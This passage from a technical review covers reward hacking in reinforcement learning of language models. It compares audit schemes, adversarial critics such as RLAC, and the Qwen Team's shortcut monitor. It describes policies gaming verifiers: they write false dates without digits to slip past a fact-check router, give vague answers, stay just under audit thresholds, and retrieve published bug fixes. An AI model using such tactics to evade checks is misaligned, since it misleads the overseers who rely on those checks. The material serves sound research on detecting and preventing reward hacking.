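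Without the division, random audits with inverse-propensity weighting kept late hacking below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs. But the policies trained this way were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on held-out problems than those trained with the targeted rule at the same budget. Some of their answers were cut off by the length limit, but letting those answers continue barely changed the gap.

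Noise is the most likely cause. A hack's reward is 1.2 in 72% of cases and −5.94 in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, whereas ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1.2. The average reward is correct, but each training step uses a small sample that may contain too many audits or too few. The missing division can't explain the loss, since the targeted rule did even better without it in the two runs tested on held-out problems.

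Clearer evidence comes from a related method that audits randomly chosen whole groups and divides the resulting change in their advantages by the audit probability, which keeps it unbiased even with normalization. In Countdown-Code it also reduced hacking, but it scored 8.0 to 11.5 points below the targeted rule on held-out problems. Auditing every pass, which gives the same update on average, scored within about two points of the targeted rule. The random method's lower scores must therefore come from its random estimate or from how it spreads its audits, not from its average update.

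The table shows the first run of each design.

| Countdown-Code design | Late hacking (%) | Late correct responses (%) | Strict checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.08 | 43.24 | 1,403 |
| Random responses, inverse-propensity weighting | 0.82 | 38.71 | 1,341 |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 2.19 | 39.77 | 1,429 |
| The same, with more audits of low-pass groups | 0.27 | 44.65 | 1,498 |
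| Every pass | 0.12 | 48.05 | 5,089 |

In one run, choosing low-pass groups more often, while still weighting by probability, recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the researchers set those probabilities using another 5,250 strict checks that are not included in the table.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's feedback alone can't guarantee a reduction in hacking, and proposed using audits to change the training update directly. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and let u be the gradient of the probability of a hack. Audits reveal which accepted responses are hacks, which makes it possible to estimate u.

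Simply subtracting u from the update could also make correct responses less likely, since the policy produces both with the same parameters. Projected audit correction therefore first removes the part of u that lies along g. The corrected update is

$$g - \lambda u_\perp, \qquad u_\perp = u - \frac{g \cdot u}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because u⊥ is at right angles to g, a very small correction does not affect how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so whatever the correction takes from hacks, it gives to correct responses. Theorem 5.1 states that hacks become less likely and correct responses more likely if

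$$\lambda \lVert u_\perp \rVert^2 > u \cdot g$$

The left side is the rate at which the correction reduces hacking, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase it. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy still produces.

Partial audits can suffice if the hacks they find are similar enough to the ones they miss that discouraging the found hacks also discourages the missed ones. If w is the direction that makes the audited hacks more likely, and w⊥ is its component perpendicular to g, the condition becomes λ(u⊥ · w⊥) > u · g. This must keep holding as the policy changes. Random audits meet the condition on average if the trainer uses inverse-propensity weights, λ is large enough, and every accepted response has some chance of being audited. The guarantee doesn't cover hacks that have no chance of being audited.

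Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had ended with 2.2% correct responses. The corrected policy got 97.2% right when they audited every accepted response. It got 95.2% right when they audited a random quarter, which took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. Subtracting the estimated hack direction without the projection gave slightly better final results, 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited. The policy improved faster with the projection, however, reaching 85.0% after five rounds with full auditing, compared with 65.6% without it.

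This test was very small, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 320 training responses per run, and the result did not hold on Countdown-Code. There, the original projection ruined the policy within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer. Late hacking then rose to 64.80%, compared with 15.20% without the projection. This single run doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantees don't cover the adapted version. But the method keeps the reward that favours hacks and relies on the correction to outweigh it, which may be hard to sustain in practice.

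### Auditing the responses a router skips

No published study appears to have tested audits against routing evasion. In the coding experiments, the simple check ran on every response and gave hacks the highest available reward. A router, by contrast, leaves some responses unchecked, and their score may fall anywhere between the scores for a false claim and a true one. The calculations below apply the audit methods to that case, using invented numbers.

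Suppose a policy gets opening dates right 40% of the time, and the fact checker gives +1 for a true date and −1 for a false one. A date stated openly is checked and earns −0.2 on average. If the policy finds wording that the router always skips, unchecked responses score 0, and the wording doesn't lower the base reward, the same date earns 0. The trainer audits a random quarter of the skipped responses.

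| What an audited response earns | Average for the skipped wording, right 40% of the time | Average for the skipped wording, right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 0 |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| +1 if true, −2 if false | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| +4 if true, −4 if false (inverse-propensity weighting) | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| *Date stated openly, for comparison* | *−0.20* | *−0.60* |

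Audits that apply the fact checker's usual score reduce the gain from evasion, but can't remove it unless they cover every skipped response. A heavier penalty for false dates can remove it, but the penalty needed depends on how often the policy is right. In the table, a penalty of −2 is just enough when the policy is right 40% of the time, and too small at 20%. Inverse-propensity weighting gives the two wordings the same expected reward at any accuracy, but makes training noisier. Equal rewards also don't push the policy to drop evasive wording it has already learned, so a trainer who starts late may need a penalty large enough to make evasive wording score worse.

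Audits can have these effects only if they sample responses that the router skipped. Re-checking responses that were already sent to the fact checker may reveal the checker's mistakes but does nothing about evasion. Every skipped response needs some chance of an audit, including responses to prompts that seem to need no facts, such as requests for wedding toasts. Otherwise, the policy could put false claims in those responses without risk of detection.

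The trainer should audit a fixed share of skipped responses rather than a fixed number. If the router skips 400 of 1,000 responses, 100 audits cover a quarter of those skipped. If evasion raises the number skipped to 800, the same 100 audits cover only an eighth, so deterrence weakens as evasion grows. Auditing a quarter of the 800 would take 200 audits. With the 200 routine checks, the fact checker would then run on 400 responses, down from 700 before the evasion (600 routine checks and 100 audits). If the trainer kept the total at 700, it could audit 500 of the 800 skipped responses, or five eighths.

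Li and colleagues' order of groups doesn't transfer directly, because a skipped response isn't always near the top of its group. A vague sentence has a large positive advantage in a group with fifteen false dates, but a large negative one in a group with fifteen true dates, where training already discourages it. An equivalent rule, which nobody appears to have tried, might first audit the skipped responses with the highest advantages and keep a small random chance of auditing each of the others.

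### Keeping the selection unpredictable

If a trainer chooses which responses to audit based on their content, the selection becomes a second router that the policy might learn to evade. A random draw made after the policy has finished writing doesn't have this weakness.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* comes closest to testing this. In one condition, responses were audited when their two proxy rewards differed by more than a set threshold. Later in training, the share of responses just below that threshold was 3.7 percentage points higher than expected (95% interval 0.1 to 7.5). Under random audits, the excess was 0.1 points. This suggests the policy had begun to keep some responses just under the threshold, although the interval almost includes zero. There was no large-scale evasion, since the share of responses audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

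In that experiment, random audits were also about as efficient per check as targeted ones, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. It targeted disagreement between proxies, which, unlike Li and colleagues' rule, doesn't reflect how strongly training is about to reinforce a response. Their rule is also harder for a single response to avoid, because it depends on how many others in the group pass. It can still fail if hacking becomes common everywhere. When caught hacks received only the reward for a failure, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the fewest passes no longer contained more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

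Wong and colleagues provide further evidence that random misses do less harm than predictable ones. They penalized LeetCode hacks using either a real monitor, such as a language model judge, or a simulated one that made errors at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The policy learned what the judge tended to miss. For example, the share of hacks that included an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the judge.

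### What the auditor must look for

An ordinary fact checker finds no false claim in the vague Opera House sentence, so the sentence keeps its unchecked score whether the trainer audits responses unpredictably or audits all of them. To lower that score, the auditor must check whether the answer contains the facts it should, for instance against a checklist written in advance, and give a low score when one is missing.

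Suppose the unchecked score is 0, vagueness lowers the base reward by 0.1, and an audited omission scores −1. The vague sentence averages −0.1 − p at an audit rate of p. A policy that gets the date right 30% of the time averages −0.4 by naming one, so being vague scores higher if the trainer audits fewer than 30% of such responses. Above that rate, the policy scores higher by naming a date that will usually be wrong. As with constant checking, a separate score for admitting ignorance would give the policy a better option.

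The auditor's mistakes matter more as audits become rarer. In their tasks, Li and colleagues used a program as the strict check, which they treated as reliable and could have run on every response. A fact checker for open-ended writing is less reliable and more expensive to run. Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger training verifier that agreed with their panel of judges 92% of the time, but their policies still learned to earn some credit that the panel rejected.

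Inverse-propensity weighting reproduces the checker's average verdict, including its errors. If the trainer audits one wedding toast in ten and the checker wrongly rejects the story of how the couple met, the weighting raises that toast's penalty from one point to ten. Over many toasts, the policy would learn to leave out personal details, as it would if every toast were checked, but from a much noisier signal.

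## Selecting checks with a critic trained against the policy

A fixed rule for selecting checks leaves the same gaps open throughout training. A trainer could instead train a second model to choose what to check, and reward it for finding the policy's mistakes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. The critic is a language model that picks out a point in the response that is probably wrong, and an outside validator tests that point.

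### One round of training

In the experiments on biographies, each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt.
2. The critic reads each response and makes four proposals. Each gives a reason, a sentence number and the suspect claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, then looks it up in Wikipedia.
4. The trainer pairs responses that passed with responses that failed, and updates the policy on these pairs with DPO.
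5. The trainer updates the critic in the same way, preferring proposals that named a real error over those that did not.

Because the policy writes new responses every round, it can learn to exploit the critic, and the critic can adapt in turn. Step 3 tests whether the claim is in the response, which stops the critic from earning reward by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the policy.

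Rewarding the critic only for confirmed errors also matters. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a code judge that was at first rewarded only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by tending to call programs faulty without testing them. Its reward rose while its accuracy on validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

The method rests on a simple equivalence. A response meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a perfect critic would need only one check per response. If R is 1 when response a to prompt s passes the check c and 0 when it fails, the two models play the game

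$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

### Results on biographies and code

Wu and colleagues trained on 120 biography topics and tested on 50 others. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences. FactTune-FS checks every fact and then applies DPO. ArmoRM is the preference model that RewardAgent uses for its base reward.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision | Validator calls |
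|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC makes far fewer validator calls because the critic sends only four of the roughly 30 facts in an eight-sentence biography to the validator. This count leaves out the compute used to train and run the critic. The gain in accuracy is small. Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, precision averaged 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for FactTune-FS, with standard deviations of about 0.016, and the number of correct facts was almost the same. On questions about medical conditions, RLAC reached 0.955 against 0.945, with about a seventh of the calls.

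For code, the critic proposes an input intended to make the policy's program fail. The validator runs both that program and a reference solution on the input and compares their outputs. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests reached 55.9, but used eleven times as many problems and ran 7.86 million tests, compared with RLAC's 192,000. The difference in test counts matters less than it would for fact checks because unit tests need so little computing.

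### What happened when the critic stopped learning

Wu and colleagues also trained policies against a critic that they froze at the start. This may be the closest published experiment to routing evasion, because a fixed component read each response and decided which part to check while the policy learned, but some check always ran. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies from the 4-billion-parameter model.

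| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Learning, but with random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

Training against the frozen critic gave higher precision, but the resulting policy stated fewer true facts than the untrained policy, even though the prompt still asked for eight sentences. The policies trained against the two critics differed by almost four correct facts, much more than the variation between repeated RLAC runs.

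The frozen critic's checks also became easier to pass. The share of claims it flagged that were correct soon rose to about 0.81, while the learning critic's share reached only about 0.6 by round 16. Part of any such rise comes from real improvement in the policy, since a more accurate biography has fewer errors to find. But both policies in the table made errors in about 18% of their claims, so the gap probably reflects how well each critic found errors.

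In the code experiments, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Its tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and according to Wu and colleagues the policy avoided them by simplifying or cutting its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The learning critic's share stayed above 39%. Final performance differed only slightly, with the policy scoring 93.3% on HumanEval with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two of the 164 problems.

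### A gap that the critic can follow

Suppose a fixed router calls the fact checker only when a response contains digits. The policy could then write "The Sydney Opera House opened the year before the first Moon landing," which gives the false date of 1968 without any digits. Because the router doesn't change, it would skip this sentence throughout training.

Under RLAC, the critic can earn reward by finding the error in the same sentence. If it proposes this claim even occasionally, the validator can confirm the error, and training makes similar proposals more likely. In the run with the larger model, though, precision fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, because the early critic often named trivial or imaginary mistakes. It first objected to a biography of the theologian Amina Wadud by saying that she is not a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected instead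 to the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in an American mosque, which was wrong because the prayer took place in a church hall.

None of this helps if the response contains no false claim. In RLAC, as under Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, an additional claim can never raise the reward, and RLAC has no base reward to penalize vagueness. A response with nothing to fault passes and gets the highest available score, which is the same score it would get unchecked.

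A better critic can strengthen the incentive to be vague. Suppose a policy gets opening dates right 40% of the time, and the critic proposes one claim to check per response. If the critic selects the date in 20% of responses, a response with a date passes 88% of the time. If it selects the date in 90% of them, the pass rate falls to 46%. The vague sentence about a long and eventful period of construction passes every time. The biographies kept their detail despite this incentive, perhaps because of the required length, but the paper does not test why.

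### Can the critic fault a hedged answer?

The biography critic must propose a claim that appears in the text. It cannot flag a missing date, because the validator would reject a claim that isn't in the sentence. The next table applies this rule and a more permissive one to several answers to the Opera House prompt. The results are inferred from the published prompts and validator design, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

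| Answer | Fault, if the claim must be in the text | Fault, if missing content counts |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in October 1968. | The date | The date |
| It may have opened around 1968, though accounts differ. | Perhaps that accounts differ | No definite date |
| It opened after a long and eventful period of construction. | None | No date |
| It opened just when the city was ready for it. | None that Wikipedia could settle | No date |

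The hedged answer is harder to check. A careful validator would reject a proposal that removed the hedge. The critic could still challenge the factual claim that accounts differ, but an encyclopedia article that gives one date may not say whether other accounts disagree.

RLAC's general definition does allow checks for omissions, since a check can be any verifiable property the output should have. The code experiments already include such checks. One program was supposed to resize a drawing canvas, but it returned a blank canvas of the new size without copying the existing pixels. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the omission made no difference. The trained critic tested it on a filled canvas, which exposed the omission because the validator had a reference solution that copied the pixels.

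Open-ended writing has no such reference, and a critic that could fault any omission would soon fault text for leaving out irrelevant details. The validator would need some way to determine which facts the prompt requires, such as a checklist written in advance. Omissions are also harder to notice than other faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted different faults into chains of reasoning and found that both people and models detected omissions least often, probably because a contradiction or an invented fact is visible in the text.

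### The case that verifiers must keep changing

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, claims more generally that no fixed reward for coding agents stays effective as the policy gets stronger. The team reasons that tests and judges only approximate what the user wants, and that a more capable policy finds more of the places where the two differ.

The main evidence comes from training models to fix bugs in real software projects, with a reward for passing the project's tests. The researchers had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut network access where a task did not need it, but some agents still found the published fix. Attempts that retrieved a published fix made up only 4.32% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

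The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including commands, network use and edits, and penalizes known shortcuts. After each interval of training, an AI reviewer inspects recent attempts, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new recurring shortcut, the team adds it to the monitor before training resumes. The results are averages over three benchmarks.

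| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut (%) | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed with a known shortcut (%) | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes (%) | 68.79 | 61.09 |

In total (the last row is the sum of the other two), the model that cheated passed more tests.

This is good evidence for monitoring, but weaker evidence for the general claim. The experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how a monitor with a fixed list would have done. The same monitor also supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut it failed to recognize would count as a clean pass. The claim can only apply to imperfect rewards, because Arunkumar and colleagues' exact scoring program never changed and the policies trained on it improved.

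Wu and colleagues' frozen critics support the claim more directly, as does *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026). In the latter, the policy exploited any frozen critic within a few hundred updates, even one with more initial training. Updating the critic on the policy's current output prevented this on some tasks, but on a number puzzle one version of the critic failed to keep up with the policy, and the policy got worse again.

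The Qwen Team's reviewer extends a list between intervals of training. Unlike RLAC, the team does not yet update the evaluator alongside the policy, and leaves this to future work.

### Cycling between exploits

A critic that learns to catch a new trick may stop catching an older one, which the policy can then use again. RLAC's published algorithm trains the critic only on current responses, so it does not protect against this. Wu and colleagues report steady improvement after the first few rounds, but their runs lasted at most 16 rounds on biographies, and the average could rise even if the policy was rotating between ways of avoiding the critic.

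Other researchers have built in safeguards. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a critic to tell a policy's answers from an expert's, and mixes all past answers into the critic's training so that it does not forget. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also replays old exploits, and trains the policy against a slowly changing average of the detector. It then freezes the detector and uses it to train a fresh policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the rate of cheating on code tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. The rate before reinforcement learning was 3.8%, so some cheating still developed even with this detector.

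The clearest failure comes from outside language modeling. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) trained a market data generator against a critic in three runs of 50 steps. All three improved until about steps 15 to 20, then declined as the generator began to exploit the critic. Two ended about where they started, and the third ended 25.4% worse.

RLAC may be more stable than these designs because its validator stays fixed. A critic that only has to tell two sources apart can succeed by using any superficial difference, but RLAC's critic is rewarded only when the error it identifies is real.

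### Blind spots in common

Wu and colleagues start the policy and the critic from the same model. If that model has wrongly learned that the Opera House opened in 1968, the policy will write that date and the critic will not flag it. The validator could correct both, but it tests only what the critic proposes.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A stronger policy makes the problem worse, because *Variation in Verification* (2025) found, across 15 generators and 15 verifiers, that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a verifier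 on its own generator's mistakes, since a verifier that does well on random errors can still miss those.

Using a different model as the critic might help, but a small model may not be capable enough. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic smaller than the generator learned superficial shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out examples, but the generator learned nothing from it.

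A trainer could also replace one of the critic's four proposals with a claim drawn at random from the response. Each claim in a 27-claim biography would then have about a 4% chance of being checked regardless of the critic's beliefs. Any errors found this way could also be used to train the critic. Nobody appears to have tested RLAC with random checks added.

### Progress against a moving reward

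A trainer can compare scores over time when the reward is fixed, but when the critic is also learning, a flat score may mean that neither model is improving or that both are. If both are improving, each has to keep adapting just to hold its relative position, which evolutionary biologists call the Red Queen effect. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies this effect in programs that language models write to fight each other.

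In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained against the frozen critic passed more of that critic's checks but stated fewer true facts. Scores from the two runs were not on the same scale, and neither are scores from the start and end of a single run. *RL-ADA* (2026), which trains a banking assistant against a simulated customer, stops training when each side's win rate has stabilized. This is a practical way to save computing time, but a stable win rate doesn't show that the assistant has become good.

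The trading experiment identified its best checkpoints with a test that was not used in training. RLAC's reported precision is less independent, because FactScore provides both the validator's verdicts and the final measurement. If FactScore wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the policy can learn to make such claims, the critic gets no reward for objecting to them, and the reported precision rises.
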